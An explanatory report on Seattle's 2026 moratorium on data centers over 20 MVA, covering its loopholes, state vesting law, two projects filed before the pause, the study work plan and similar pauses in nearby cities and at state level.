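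The law doesn't shut down any operating data center or prevent a company from discussing electricity with City Light. It also adds a definition of "data center" to the land-use code. The moratorium will expire, but the ordinance doesn't give an end date for the definition. If the pause ended without new rules, the definition would remain in the code, but Seattle would have no special restrictions on building data centers.

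### Applying the limits

The table shows how the ordinance would apply to several hypothetical applications filed during the pause. Each facility is mainly for computing and needs the usual backup equipment.

| Application | Capacity afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New 25 MVA facility | 25 MVA | Forbidden |
| Warehouse becomes a 25 MVA facility | 25 MVA | Forbidden |
| New 15 MVA facility | 15 MVA | Allowed |
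| Facility operating at 10 MVA on 11 June 2026 adds 20 MVA | 30 MVA | Allowed |
| The same facility adds 25 MVA | 35 MVA | Forbidden |
| Facility that opened after 11 June 2026 grows from 15 to 25 MVA | 25 MVA | Forbidden |
| Two new 15 MVA buildings on one site | 30 MVA together | Unclear |

"Allowed" means only that the moratorium doesn't apply. The project would still need the usual permits and enough electricity.

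The operating 10 MVA facility can triple in size to 30 MVA, while a new data center can't exceed 20 MVA. The exemption depends on how much a facility adds and whether it was operating when the law took effect, so its final size doesn't matter. An operating 40 MVA data center, if Seattle had one, could grow to 60 MVA.

The largest gap in the ordinance's wording affects cases like the two 15 MVA buildings. The ordinance covers a data center that is part of a larger project, but it has no rule for adding up several smaller ones. Whether the ban applies to the two buildings depends on the meaning of "facility", which the ordinance doesn't define. If a facility is a single building, each one is below the limit and the city has to process both applications. If it is everything that one owner runs on a site, the total is 30 MVA and the ban applies.

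This could matter for projects like those companies proposed in April. A 54 MW data center needs about 57 MVA, so a developer could divide it among three buildings of 19 MVA each. The buildings might share a substation, a security gate and a cooling plant. Treating them as one facility would fit the council's purpose better, since the findings refer to the "combined and cumulative impacts" of large electrical loads. But a developer could reply that the council could have written an aggregation rule and didn't.

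The exemption for expansions raises a similar problem. It covers "an application" to add no more than 20 MVA, but doesn't clearly prevent the same facility from applying for another 20 MVA a few months later. GeekWire understood the law as letting each existing data center add up to 20 MVA. That is the more sensible reading, because the council would have had little reason to include a limit that a company could avoid by filing twice.

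"Capacity" is also undefined. It could mean the size of the utility connection, the power available to the computers or the rating of the installed electrical equipment. Data centers often duplicate equipment to keep running if one part fails. A facility that draws at most 15 MVA might have two 15 MVA supplies, and the city would have to decide whether to count 15 or 30.

The council did give permit staff a way to notice such cases. It directed the Department of Construction and Inspections to require every land-use permit application to state its electrical capacity in MVA. An application without the number is incomplete. Staff will be able to see that a building needs 19 MVA, but the requirement doesn't specify how to treat two identical buildings next door.

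### Hospitals, 911 centers and room to grow

In the Seattle City Council statement on the vote, Lin said smaller data centers were spared because 911 call centers, city services, hospitals, universities and cancer research depend on them. Many of these organizations rent space in co-location centers. If their data center could not add capacity for a year, they might have to move equipment elsewhere or put off replacing it. According to the findings, the council also wanted to protect the investment that owners had already made.

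But the exemption depends on the building, not on who uses it. A co-location center can use all of its extra 20 MVA for AI companies even if it serves no hospitals, while a hospital that wanted a new 25 MVA data center would have to wait. An exemption for particular users would have fit Lin's reasons more closely, but it would have been harder to enforce because a co-location center has many customers and they change.

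Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Krieg that the amendment "invalidates a large amount of what this moratorium was meant to accomplish." The journalist Adam Willems, who covered the bill for The Guardian, calculated a "doomsday scenario" in which existing data centers add 600 MW, or 20 MW at each of about 30 facilities. That total exceeds the 369 MW of the five April projects by more than half.

The total depends on how many data centers Seattle has. When Rinck asked council staff at a special committee meeting on 11 May, nobody could give a definite answer, according to South Seattle Emerald. The newspaper found at least a dozen on the website Data Center Map. KIRO 7's *Seattle City Council holds public hearing on future of AI data centers* (2026) reported 59, apparently from the same site. The larger figure probably includes suburbs such as Tukwila, where the moratorium doesn't apply. At 20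 MVA each, a dozen data centers could add 240 MVA and 59 could add 1,180 MVA.

Growth on the scale of 600 MW is very unlikely. An average existing data center would have to grow to more than 15 times its current size to use its full allowance, and many occupy part of a downtown building with little room to expand. City Light would also have to find the power, and an expansion of 10 MVA or more would fall under its large-load policy.

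Even so, Jones's objection is reasonable. If just three facilities used their full allowance, they would add about 57 MW, more than the smallest of the April projects. An allowance of 5 MVA would have let an average existing data center more than quadruple its capacity, which seems enough for hospitals and 911 centers over one year. The council doesn't appear to have explained why they would need 20 MVA. An expansion of less than 10 MVA also seems to fall outside the large-load policy, so it would be subject to neither the moratorium nor the special electricity price.

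Krieg reported that campaigners hardly reacted when Lin proposed the amendment, and that 350 Seattle still appreciated the council's goodwill and speed.

### The state law behind the pause

Cities normally hold a public hearing before they change their zoning rules. A Washington statute, section 36.70A.390 of the Revised Code of Washington (RCW), lets them adopt a moratorium first and hold the hearing afterwards. Otherwise, developers who saw the hearing notice could file applications before the rules changed. Under the state's vesting rule, the city generally has to judge a sufficiently complete application by the law in force on the day it was filed.

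Seattle gave up much of this advantage by announcing its plans 42 days before the moratorium took effect. One company, Digital Realty, filed plans for a downtown data center 11 days before the council vote.

The statute, as the Washington State Legislature publishes it, attaches several conditions to this power:

- **Hearing.** The city has to hold one within 60 days of adopting the moratorium. (The statute's odd phrase is "within at least sixty days", but MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning* treats 60 days as the deadline.)
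- **Findings.** The city has to adopt findings of fact that justify the pause, either before the hearing or immediately after it.
- **Length.** A moratorium can last six months, or up to a year if the city has a work plan for related studies.
- **Renewal.** The city can renew it for "one or more six-month periods", but each renewal needs another hearing and new findings.

Seattle held its hearing on 15 July, 36 days after the vote. It also attached a work plan, which is why the pause lasts 365 days. Without one, the moratorium would have had to end by 11 December 2026. It will expire on 11 June 2027 unless the council ends it sooner or renews it.

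The ordinance repeats the statute's wording, which allows "one or more" six-month renewals, and neither text sets a maximum. One renewal would extend the pause to December 2027 and a second to June 2028. The council could therefore continue the pause for years, but it would have to defend it in public every six months. Its announcements in April and June mentioned a possible extension of "an additional six months", which sounds like a single renewal.

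### Was there an emergency?

The council declared a public emergency so that the law could take effect as soon as the mayor signed it. In its findings, the council described data centers as heavy users of power and water that can produce harmful noise and heat. It said that large electrical loads, emissions and water use may together exceed the city's infrastructure, require unplanned spending, harm the environment and residents' health, and make climate goals harder to meet. The council didn't estimate how likely these harms were, and said that one reason for the pause was to allow time to analyze them.

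The findings go further and describe an "imminent threat to public health and safety," which is hard to accept literally. The five projects were still inquiries in April and years from opening, so no large data center was about to start making noise or using water.

The risk from new applications was more immediate. A company could gain the right to build under the old rules on the day it filed a complete enough application, years before the building opened. The council came close to this argument when it found that the city should set its fees and development rules before anyone files for a large data center. This is a better reason for urgency than the health threat, and Digital Realty's filing supports it.

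The council included the health threat in its findings to justify a separate exemption, which let it adopt the moratorium without an environmental review. Washington's State Environmental Policy Act (SEPA) requires such a review for many public decisions, including changes to land-use rules. Seattle's code allows an exemption when the city must prevent an imminent threat and has too little time to complete the review. The moratorium left little to review because a temporary ban on applications causes no construction.

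The exemption covers only the temporary ban. It doesn't excuse a data center from environmental review, and the permanent zoning rules will probably need their own review, which could take time. At the meeting where the committee first discussed the moratorium bill, Rinck said that SEPA constraints had prevented a vote on two of her amendments to a housing bill. A speaker from Habitat for Humanity said that appeals over environmental reviews had delayed other land-use legislation by months. The committee was then considering a bill to remove those appeals.

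### Resolution 32204

The council passed Resolution 32204, which Juarez sponsored, on the same day as the moratorium. Unlike an ordinance, which is a law developers must obey, a resolution states what the council intends and what it wants from city departments. This one directs them and the Mayor's Office to study how data centers affect the electrical grid, water use, utility rates, land use, jobs and public health. The council wanted the results to guide later laws and budgets.

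The draft resolution defined data centers much more broadly than the ordinance does. It included buildings and infrastructure that support servers, data storage, networking equipment, batteries or backup generators, and the council's summary gives no minimum size. The broader definition suits a study, because the city can't compare large and small data centers if it looks only at large ones.

The council unanimously adopted an amendment by Bob Kettle that expanded the resolution's list of subjects to include the reliance of government, healthcare and education on existing data centers. The amendment also specified that AI was driving the demand for "hyperscale" facilities.

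The resolution also stated the council's intention to create a separate rate for large data centers, according to Sundberg. That part had the widest reach, since City Light's rates also apply to its customers outside Seattle. The council called the resolution a "strict policy framework", but it mainly requested studies. The enforceable rules were in the moratorium and the July rate ordinance.

### The work plan

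The ordinance includes a work plan that assigns the studies to particular departments and gives them deadlines, but it contains no penalty for a department that misses one.

| Task | Responsible | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity analysis and proposed rates | City Light | 1 July 2026 | Council passed City Light's strategic plan, with a new rate for large data centers, on 7 July and the rate ordinance on 21 July |
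| Water analysis and proposed rates | Seattle Public Utilities | 30 October 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Zoning analysis and draft law | Department of Construction and Inspections | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Community benefits framework | Office of Sustainability and Environment | 1 February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Action on the zoning proposal | City Council | March 2027 | Not yet due |

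The zoning proposal will matter most to developers because it is meant to replace the moratorium. The department must consider how far apart data centers should be, which could prevent a cluster like the one in Tukwila's industrial park. It must also propose design and environmental building standards and treat large data centers differently from small, medium and co-located ones. Seattle could end up with several size classes instead of a single 20 MVA threshold.

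A permanent ban on all data centers seems unlikely. Lin said at a meeting in May that he didn't expect the city to impose one, but that it needed appropriate regulations, according to Axios. In July KIRO 7 reported that the city was still considering whether to renew the moratorium, adopt permanent rules or prohibit new AI data centers. A ban on AI data centers would be hard to write into a zoning code, because the same building can hold servers for AI one year and for hospital records the next.

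The community benefits framework covers what a data center should give the city in return for permission to build. The Office of Sustainability and Environment leads its development and should consult unions, environmental groups, tribes, neighborhood groups, the regional air agency and the industry, among others. The office must consider limits on noise and pollution, labor standards, and independently verified reports of energy and water use. It can also consider contributions to affordable housing, daycare, transportation, tree planting or district energy, which could include piping waste heat to nearby buildings.

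The framework's value will depend on how much of it is mandatory. Jones told Sundberg in May that promising voluntary community benefits was "part of the national data center playbook" and a substitute for taxes and normal enforcement. Sundberg added that such agreements need specific promises and strong ways to enforce them. The final work plan allows voluntary commitments or, where the city has the legal authority, permit requirements. A permit requirement for quiet fans, for example, would give the city something to enforce if a company changed its mind after getting its permit.

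The zoning proposal is due in January and the benefits framework by 1 February. This order makes it harder to turn parts of the framework into permit requirements, because the city would have to coordinate the two before either is finished or amend the zoning bill after the council receives it.

The work plan requires the department to align its proposal with state law, which may soon change. On 30 November, Governor Bob Ferguson announced that he would seek what he called the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country, Sundberg reported. The legislature's 2027 session should run into late April, so Seattle's council could vote in March without knowing the state's final rules.

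If the council acts by the end of March, it will have more than ten weeks before the moratorium expires. It could use that time to wait for the legislature or finish an environmental review, and it could renew the pause if it needed more time. Juarez probably won't take part in the final decision. She held her seat by appointment, and Krieg reported in June that the council would lose her after the November election.

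## Projects filed before the moratorium

Two large projects can go ahead during the pause because their developers filed plans before it took effect on 11 June. Krieg identifies them as Digital Realty's six-story building at 301 Virginia Street, downtown, and a nine-story building in SoDo. Citing The Seattle Times, she reports that together they would add nearly 100 MW at peak, which is about 5 percent of City Light's record peak. If the estimate that the city's existing data centers use 40 MW in total is right, the two projects would use more than twice as much.

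### How a project vests

In most states, a developer can rely on the old rules only after getting a permit and spending substantial money on the project. Washington's Supreme Court set an earlier point in *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), holding that the right to build vests when the developer applies for a building permit, as long as the project complies with the zoning in force that day. The court wanted a fixed date so that judges wouldn't have to work out whether a city had stalled a permit or a developer had rushed one.

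The legislature later wrote the rule into state law for building permits and for subdividing land into lots. But a large project in Seattle usually also needs a Master Use Permit, which covers zoning, environmental review and often design review. Developers normally apply for it first because it doesn't require the detailed construction drawings that a building permit does.

In *Erickson & Associates v. McLerran* (1994), a Seattle developer argued that a project should vest when its developer applies for a Master Use Permit. The state Supreme Court instead upheld the city's rule, which set a later date. Seattle has since allowed projects that go through design review to vest earlier. The table gives the usual dates.

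| Application | Main law | When it vests |
|---|---|---|
| Building permit | RCW 19.27.095 | When the developer files a complete application |
| Subdivision | RCW 58.17.033 | When the developer files a complete application |
| Master Use Permit without design review | Seattle Municipal Code 23.76.026 | When the city decides, or when the developer files a complete building permit application, if that is earlier |
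| Master Use Permit with design review | Seattle Municipal Code 23.76.026 | When the developer files a complete application for early design guidance, if the permit application follows in time |

Early design guidance is the first stage of design review, when a developer may have little more than sketches of the building's size and shape. A company that takes this route can therefore secure the old zoning rules long before it finishes designing the building.

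When Kirkland, across Lake Washington from Seattle, adopted a moratorium, a developer had applied for a shoreline permit for an apartment project but not for a building permit. In *Potala Village Kirkland v. City of Kirkland* (2014), the Court of Appeals held that the shoreline application did not vest the project, so it was not protected from later zoning changes and the moratorium applied.

Seattle's ordinance bans the "processing, or approval" of applications for large data centers as well as their filing. Read literally, that would freeze every pending application, because the ordinance has no exception for earlier ones. But a city ordinance can't override state law, so the city has to judge any application that vested before 11 June by the code in force before the moratorium. The ban on processing and approval still matters for a project like the one in Kirkland, whose developer had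 filed something but hadn't yet vested.

Shortly before the vote, the city's permit department gave a stricter account. Its spokesperson said the downtown project could proceed if all its paperwork and permits were in place before the moratorium, according to KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium*. Almost no early filing would meet that test, since large projects take many months to get their permits. Vesting exists to protect applicants who are still waiting. The spokesperson may have meant that the application had to be complete, which is a much easier requirement.

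State law gives a city 28 days to tell an applicant whether an application is complete. Digital Realty filed on 29 May, so Seattle had until 26 June to answer, about two weeks after the moratorium began. If the application was complete when filed, a later confirmation from the city would not change the vesting date.

### 301 Virginia Street

Digital Realty is a real estate investment trust from Austin, Texas, with more than 300 data centers worldwide. It filed its plans 11 days before the council's vote and 13 days before the moratorium took effect, and the effective date is the one that matters legally.

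The company wants to demolish a former Bed Bath & Beyond store and the parking garage above it. According to GeekWire, four of the new building's six floors would hold the data center, and the rest would hold a laboratory, offices and shops. The current tenant, an art and music venue called Cannonball Arts, has a short lease, according to DJC's *Proposed 301 Virginia data center gains more detail, with public meeting ahead* (2026). (DJC is the Daily Journal of Commerce, a Seattle business newspaper.)

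Clise Properties owns the whole block. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington* that Digital Realty was still studying in early June whether the site was suitable, and that a Clise spokesperson called this "the beginning of what can be a very long process." Digital Realty told the Puget Sound Business Journal that it hadn't worked out how much power the building would need.

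Digital Realty's project was probably not one of the five reported in April. City Light had already estimated grid costs for those five, which were all planned for the industrial south of the city. City Light named three of the four companies behind them, and Digital Realty was not among the three. The unnamed fourth company had canceled its request by mid-April.

#### How big is it?

Oladimeji describes a "58,000 sq ft" project, but that figure is probably the area of the land. Data Center Map's *301 Virginia Street* lists 58,000 square feet as the size of the site. If it were the building's total floor area, each of the six stories would have about 9,700 square feet, which is small for a building that would replace a store and garage on the larger part of a city block. Six floors covering the whole site would total 348,000 square feet, or 406,000 with a full basement.

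Floor area is a poor predictor of how much electricity a data center will use, though. Digital Realty's existing data center in the Westin Building, a few blocks away, has 13 MW of capacity in a tower of about 400,000 square feet. A smaller plan for SoDo would put up to 20 MW in about 45,600 square feet. Some of the difference is due to space in the Westin Building that isn't for servers, but newer machines can also use much more power in the same space.

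Krieg reports that 301 Virginia is large enough that the moratorium would have blocked it. That means it would need more than 20 MVA, or about 19 MW, which is 1.5 times the capacity of Digital Realty's data center in the Westin Building.

#### "Not an AI data center"

Digital Realty told KIRO 7 that the building would be "highly connected, network-dense" and "not an AI data center." This is plausible because the Westin Building is a carrier hotel, where many telecommunications companies connect their networks and exchange traffic. A second building nearby would let customers reach those networks over short cables. A company that only wanted space and power to train AI models would have little reason to pay for a downtown block.

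But the description doesn't limit who can rent the space. Digital Realty plans a co-location center, so its customers could run AI on their own machines. A location near many networks can also suit AI services that have to respond to users quickly. Permits regulate the building, its noise and its generators, and the city would have difficulty holding the company to a statement about its customers' software.

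The label makes no legal difference either, because the moratorium applies to large data centers whatever they compute. The label may matter more for public opinion. The passersby KIRO 7 interviewed mostly accepted the project, as long as it was environmentally friendly.

#### An older data center on the same block

DJC's *Why the new Bed Bath & Beyond data center plan is also an old plan* (2026) describes the May filing as a proposal to alter an existing underground data center on the block. Digital Realty said only that the site had "previously supported in part" a data center, which could mean the older one has closed.

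Digital Realty might also have a way around the ban that doesn't depend on vested rights. If the underground facility was still running on 11 June, the exemption for expansions might cover the new building. But it is hard to describe demolishing a garage and putting up six stories as expanding an underground facility, and the exemption wouldn't apply if the project adds more than 20 MVA.

### The nine-story project in SoDo

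The SoDo project is harder to identify, but the best candidate is a plan for 3625 First Avenue South, just south of the Spokane Street Viaduct. The Carlyle Group, a large investment firm, bought the 4.6-acre property about five years ago for $22 million and later demolished the cold-storage buildings there. In the last week of April 2026, an engineering firm, PacLand, filed a plan for a three-building data center, according to Miller. It was to have four stories and 266,000 to 320,000 square feet.

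That plan had four stories, not nine, but it later grew. *Duwamish area data center plan doubles in size* (Miller, 2026) reported on 22 June that it was nearly twice as large and named Carlyle as the company proposing it. Going from four stories to nine on a slightly smaller footprint would nearly double the floor area. The location and filing date also fit. Carlyle's plan is probably the nine-story project, although no one seems to have reported this directly.

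Another SoDo proposal is easy to confuse with it. Colossus Data Center Advisors wants to put a data center in the complex that houses Starbucks' headquarters, at 2401 Utah Avenue South (Oladimeji, 2026, *20MW Data Center Proposed for Starbucks' Seattle HQ in Washington*). The main building also has nine stories, but it dates from 1915, and the data center would take up only part of it and part of a neighboring building. The data center's capacity would be "less than 20MW", so it would need vested rights only if that capacity exceeded the moratorium's limit of about 19 MW.

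#### Was it one of the original five?

Carlyle's plan could be one of the five requests from April under another name. Prologis and Equinix were still considering three sites in May, two of them in SoDo, and either company could have planned to buy or lease Carlyle's land. PacLand did not name its client, and Miller could not say in April who would use the buildings.

If the two vested projects need nearly 100 MW and 301 Virginia accounts for more than 19 MW of that, the SoDo project needs less than about 81 MW, so it could be the 54 or 75 MW request but not the 120 MW one. The downtown building would then need about 45 or 25 MW, respectively. It is just as possible that Carlyle's plan is a sixth project.

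The stated value of $220 million is not enough to estimate the data center's capacity. At more than $20 million per megawatt, that sum would pay for less than 11 MW, but permit values usually cover the building and not the computers, so the finished data center would cost much more.

#### Did the larger plan vest too?

Eleven days after the moratorium took effect on 11 June, Miller reported that Carlyle's project had nearly doubled. The city had to decide whether the larger design was a revision of the April application or a new application, which the moratorium forbids, only if the developer submitted it after the moratorium began. The downtown plan doesn't raise this legal question.

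Developers routinely revise their plans, often because the city asks them to, so vested rights have to survive some changes. But if every revised plan kept its original filing date, a company could file a small plan before a ban and enlarge it later. The SoDo project is apparently going ahead at nine stories, which suggests that the city accepted the change or that the change came before the moratorium. Neither the city nor Carlyle appears to have explained which.

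### The October review

In October the permit department scheduled a public meeting on the downtown project, according to DJC's *Meeting on data center downtown* (2026). The department took comments online at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, 20 October. Krieg's article, published that morning, gave the date as 17 October, which was a Saturday. 350 Seattle asked its supporters to demand a delay, arguing that there was still time to stop the projects, slow them or reduce their harm.

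Krieg reported that the department was considering whether the project needed more environmental review. Under SEPA, the state's environmental review law, the city decides whether a project is likely to significantly harm the environment. If not, the project can continue, sometimes with conditions. If so, the developer has to pay for an environmental impact statement, a detailed study that can easily take a year.

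That first decision affects more than the schedule, because the city can refuse a project on environmental grounds only if an impact statement finds significant harm that reasonable conditions can't fix. Anyone hoping to stop the building through SEPA therefore has to ask for a full study. In *Polygon Corporation v. City of Seattle* (1978), the state Supreme Court upheld Seattle's refusal, on environmental grounds, to permit a condominium tower on Queen Anne Hill.

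The city still looks unlikely to reject 301 Virginia. The likely local harms are noise and diesel exhaust, and the city can address both through conditions such as quieter fans, sound walls or limits on generator testing. Environmental review also covers electricity use, but City Light can argue that its new terms for large data centers already address it.

Opponents can gain even less from design review, which covers a building's shape, materials and relation to the street. It might lead to more shops at ground level or a less blank wall on Third Avenue, but it isn't a way to reject a use that the zoning allows.

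Ben Jones of 350 Seattle hoped the moratorium would outlast the AI boom, and a year-long study might still delay a vested project until the boom ends. Digital Realty tentatively plans to start demolition and construction in 2027. A delay would matter less to its project if the company is right that most of its customers would be ordinary businesses. A delay also wouldn't make the project subject to the moratorium, because a vested application normally stays vested while the city reviews it.

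By early December, no news outlet appears to have reported a decision on the environmental review.

### Could Seattle have studied data centers without a pause?

The opinion piece in The Seattle Times suggested studying data centers while still accepting applications. That would be reasonable in most states, where a developer who had only filed an application would usually have to follow the new rules, so a city would lose little by taking its time.

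The council doesn't expect to act on permanent zoning until March 2027, 11 months after the first news of the projects. Without a pause, Washington's vesting rule would have let any company file during that time under a code that didn't define data centers, and keep those rules for years. The council gave a version of this reason in its findings.

The two filings are good evidence that the danger was real. Carlyle and Digital Realty both filed plans within six weeks of the mayor's first statement about a moratorium. Digital Realty filed even though it was still deciding whether the site was suitable and didn't know how much power it would need. An application costs little compared with a building worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so filing early makes sense even for a company that may never build.

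| Date (2026) | City | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Wilson says the city is exploring a moratorium | |
| 27–29 April | | News of PacLand's plan for Carlyle's SoDo site |
| 30 April | Councilmembers announce the bill | |
| 19 May | Council introduces the bill | |
| 29 May | | Digital Realty files for 301 Virginia |
| 9 June | Council passes the moratorium | |
| 11 June | Moratorium takes effect | |
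| 22 June | | Miller reports that Carlyle's plan has nearly doubled |

But a critic can use the same dates to argue that talk of a moratorium caused the rush. In April, Miller noted that filing early could be a way to avoid a ban or prepare a legal challenge to one. If the city had said nothing about a pause, Carlyle and Digital Realty might have waited until their plans were further along, and new rules might have taken effect before they filed.

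There is some truth to this, but it isn't clear how much. Digital Realty called its filing "part of a standard permitting process", and a six-story proposal takes time to prepare, so work on it may well have begun before the April news. Carlyle had been looking for a use for its land for years. The announcement may have brought the filings forward by a few weeks or months without prompting either project.

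A study without a pause would also have given developers a reason to hurry. A city can't consult unions, neighbors and the data center industry about stricter zoning in secret, so companies would have known that tougher rules were coming. They would have had most of a year to file instead of less than eight weeks. The critic's objection is therefore a better argument against announcing the moratorium so early than against having one.

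Vesting gives the two projects limited protection. It exempts them from later zoning rules, such as a minimum distance between data centers or new limits on size. It doesn't give them cheap power, because City Light's July policy should still apply to both buildings. The city can also still impose conditions through environmental review, but it has probably lost the chance to keep the buildings off their sites or to require community benefits that the old code didn't mention.

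The Seattle City Council could have reduced that loss by passing a simple six-month ban in early May, without a work plan, and amending it later. Instead, it spent the time on the size limit, the exemption for existing data centers and the list of studies. No company had formally asked for service when the council announced the bill, so council members may have thought they had time.

A hastily written ban might have stopped a hospital from adding servers, but a few weeks' delay would have done little harm because almost any such expansion can wait that long. A ban in effect by 28 May would have covered Digital Realty's project, which was filed the next day. To cover Carlyle's plan as well, the council would have had to act within about ten days of the mayor's first statement, before the council had announced a bill.

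## Outside the city limits: nearby cities, the state and other pauses

A ban in early May would still not have applied to the projects in Tukwila, because Seattle's land-use code covers only land within the city limits. Seattle City Light also serves places outside the city. Its July policy applies there too, but other governments decide whether to permit data centers.

Two of the five April projects were planned for Tukwila, where Seattle's moratorium does not apply. One was Sabey's 68 MW request, and the other was one of the three projects that remained in May, with a capacity of 54, 75 or 120 MW. Together they made up between 33 and 51 percent of the five projects' 369 MW. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine placed all five within Seattle, which overstates the moratorium's reach.

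Tukwila's zoning is fairly open to data centers. The city permits them in seven commercial and industrial districts (Bauer, 2026, *How Can Local Governments Prepare for Data Centers?*). City of Tukwila's *Data Center Regulations* defines a data center as a secure, climate-controlled building of any size with backup power and network equipment. In mid-July, South Seattle Emerald reported that Tukwila had no legislation on data centers, apparently meaning no pause or new restrictions, and that City Light's new rate would affect no more than five data centers there.

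### Would the projects just move?

Joe Nguyen of the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce had this problem in mind when he called the city's policies more symbolic than functional. "It's not like they're going to go away," he told Axios of data centers, pointing to Seattle's own growing reliance on AI and cloud computing. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reports that some residents of Lansing, Michigan, had a similar worry when their city adopted a 182-day pause in July.

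Whether a move defeats the purpose of a ban depends on where the project goes.

| Where a refused project goes | City Light's other customers | Power supply in the Northwest | Noise and exhaust in Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tukwila, or another place City Light serves | Rely on the July policy to protect their bills | No relief | Mostly avoided, but neighbors a few miles away get them |
| Elsewhere in the Northwest | Don't pay for its wires, but City Light may compete with its utility for power | No relief | Avoided |
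| Another part of the country | Unaffected | Relief | Avoided |
| Nowhere, because the company drops it | Unaffected | Relief | Avoided |

Nguyen's argument is therefore strong on energy if projects stay in the region, but weaker on noise, diesel exhaust and industrial land, which are local problems that a local ban can prevent.

There isn't much evidence on which of these outcomes is most common. Davis Wright Tremaine told its business readers in the spring that contingency locations were "a must" because local rules were changing quickly. Since developers already ask several utilities for power at once, many probably have a second site in mind before anyone refuses the first. This also makes displacement hard to measure, because a company that is refused at one site and builds at another may have planned to build at both.

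East Wenatchee, in central Washington, paused cryptocurrency mining in 2018 and replaced the pause with permanent rules in 2019. *Washington Moratoria*, mjbommar's online record of local pauses, cites regional reports that pauses in the area coincided with a redirection of bitcoin investment. The timing alone doesn't show that the pauses caused it, and bitcoin miners are unusually mobile. They need cheap power and an internet connection but have no customers who want to visit the machines, whereas a co-location center near Seattle may depend on such customers.

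After withdrawing from Tukwila, Sabey was building a campus in Indianapolis the size of about 18 football fields, according to the local news outlet Mirror Indy (2026). Sabey blamed design constraints for its withdrawal, and no public evidence connects the two sites. National developers nearly always have another project under way, so a project elsewhere doesn't by itself show that a company moved it from the Seattle area.

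Sundberg noted in May that The Wall Street Journal had found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects in 2025. That count doesn't show whether the delayed projects will still open on their original sites or whether the blocked ones will reappear in other counties under different names. None of the five Seattle requests seems to have resurfaced publicly in another region.

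Where developers build instead probably depends most on the type of data center. According to GeekWire, Councilmember Bob Kettle noted that Amazon's data centers cluster in Oregon and Microsoft's in Quincy, so the pause mainly affects developers who build for others. Those developers might accept Tukwila or Renton in place of SoDo, but a site in eastern Washington would suit fewer of their customers. Distance would matter less to customers who wanted space for AI training, which can happen almost anywhere.

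A city can protect its own land and customers, but it can't do much about the growth in demand across its region. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council projects that data centers and chip factories could add 2,200 to 4,800 average megawatts of demand by 2030, according to MRSC. That is two to four times City Light's entire average load. The five projects, running at full power, would have accounted for 8 to 17 percent of the increase.

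Moving elsewhere is also getting harder. Hillsboro, a center of Oregon's technology industry, adopted the state's first pause on 27 July, for 120 days (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*). In Cle Elum, about 80 miles east of Seattle, officials introduced a moratorium to block a 20 MW project, but as of August the developer still planned to build it (Oladimeji, 2026, *Washington Officials Introduce Data Center Moratorium to Block 20MW Project*). Some places have chosen conditions instead of a pause. Anchorage limits data centers to commercial and industrial zones and requires developers to show that the utility has enough capacity.

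### Pauses near Seattle

MRSC lists nine Washington cities and counties that have adopted moratoriums: Seattle, Burien, Federal Way, Renton, Marysville, Moses Lake, Spokane, Skagit County and Snohomish County. The table compares Seattle with three of its neighbors and is based partly on MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*.

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Data centers covered | Served by City Light? |
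|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 9 June | One year | Over 20 MVA | Yes |
| Snohomish County | 24 June | Six months | All, on unincorporated land | No |
| Burien | 29 June | One year | Over 20 MVA | Partly |
| Federal Way | 7 July | One year | All | No |

Burien's *Ordinance No. 905* closely copies Seattle's law, with the same three-part definition of a data center and many of the same findings. Councilmember Eddie Lin had argued for this kind of shared definition. The Burien council's vote was unanimous, according to The B-Town Blog (2026).

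The Burien and Seattle laws differ in two ways that matter to developers. Burien's has no exemption for expansions, so an operating 10 MVA facility could grow to 30 MVA in Seattle but apparently not in Burien. Burien's also states that the pause doesn't affect vested rights if the developer filed a completed application before it began. Seattle's ordinance leaves that to state law.

Federal Way, about 20 miles south of Seattle, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers, although Council President Susan Honda said the city had received no applications or expressions of interest. Josie (2026) reported in *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* that residents had heard a large warehouse would replace the Wild Waves amusement park and feared it would be a data center. The plans made that unlikely because they described a building of more than a million square feet with truck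 loading docks on two sides, which a data center doesn't need. Jeff Stock had also answered "Absolutely not" when councilmembers asked him about building a data center on the property.

Washington's vesting rule makes an early pause useful, even though the law might seem symbolic. Federal Way's council added the ordinance to its agenda at the start of the meeting and passed it that evening, so developers had almost no time to file, compared with 42 days in Seattle.

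Renton, which gets some of its power from City Light, took longer. Its council asked city staff on 1 June to start work on a moratorium, according to Auburn Reporter's *Renton City Council sets AI data center moratorium in motion* (2026). MRSC later listed Renton among the places that had adopted one. Renton's code already limited data centers to 200,000 square feet. The ban in Milton, a small city south of Federal Way, goes further than any of these pauses because it covers every zone and has no end date.

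Lin said in April that Seattle needed to "engage with neighboring jurisdictions", according to the Seattle City Council. Tukwila and King County would be the obvious places to start, but neither appears in MRSC's lists of moratoriums, which give examples and may be incomplete.

Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Sundberg in May that his group was interested in a countywide ordinance. In Washington, a county's zoning applies only to land outside its cities, which is why Snohomish County's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* (2026) covers only unincorporated areas. A similar zoning law in King County would cover the unincorporated land that City Light serves but not Tukwila, so it would not do what the campaigners need. Stopping a large data center in Tukwila would take a decision by Tukwila or the state.

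### The workgroup and House Bill 2515

The state began studying data centers more than a year before Seattle did. In February 2025 Governor Bob Ferguson, a Democrat, signed an executive order creating a workgroup of state agencies, utilities, environmental groups, unions and companies (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Bob Ferguson signs Executive Order establishing a data center workgroup*, 2025). He asked it for policies that would "balance industry growth, tax revenue needs, energy constraints, and sustainability" (Washington State Department of Revenue, *Data Center Workgroup*, 2025).

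The workgroup's draft recommendations reflected that balance. They would have required data centers to report their daily and peak water use to the state each year, and extended a sales tax exemption for data centers to every county while adding clean energy requirements, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025). Members agreed that utilities had ways to protect other customers from higher bills but disagreed about whether those were enough. The workgroup released a preliminary report in December 2025 and planned to finish it after consulting tribes.

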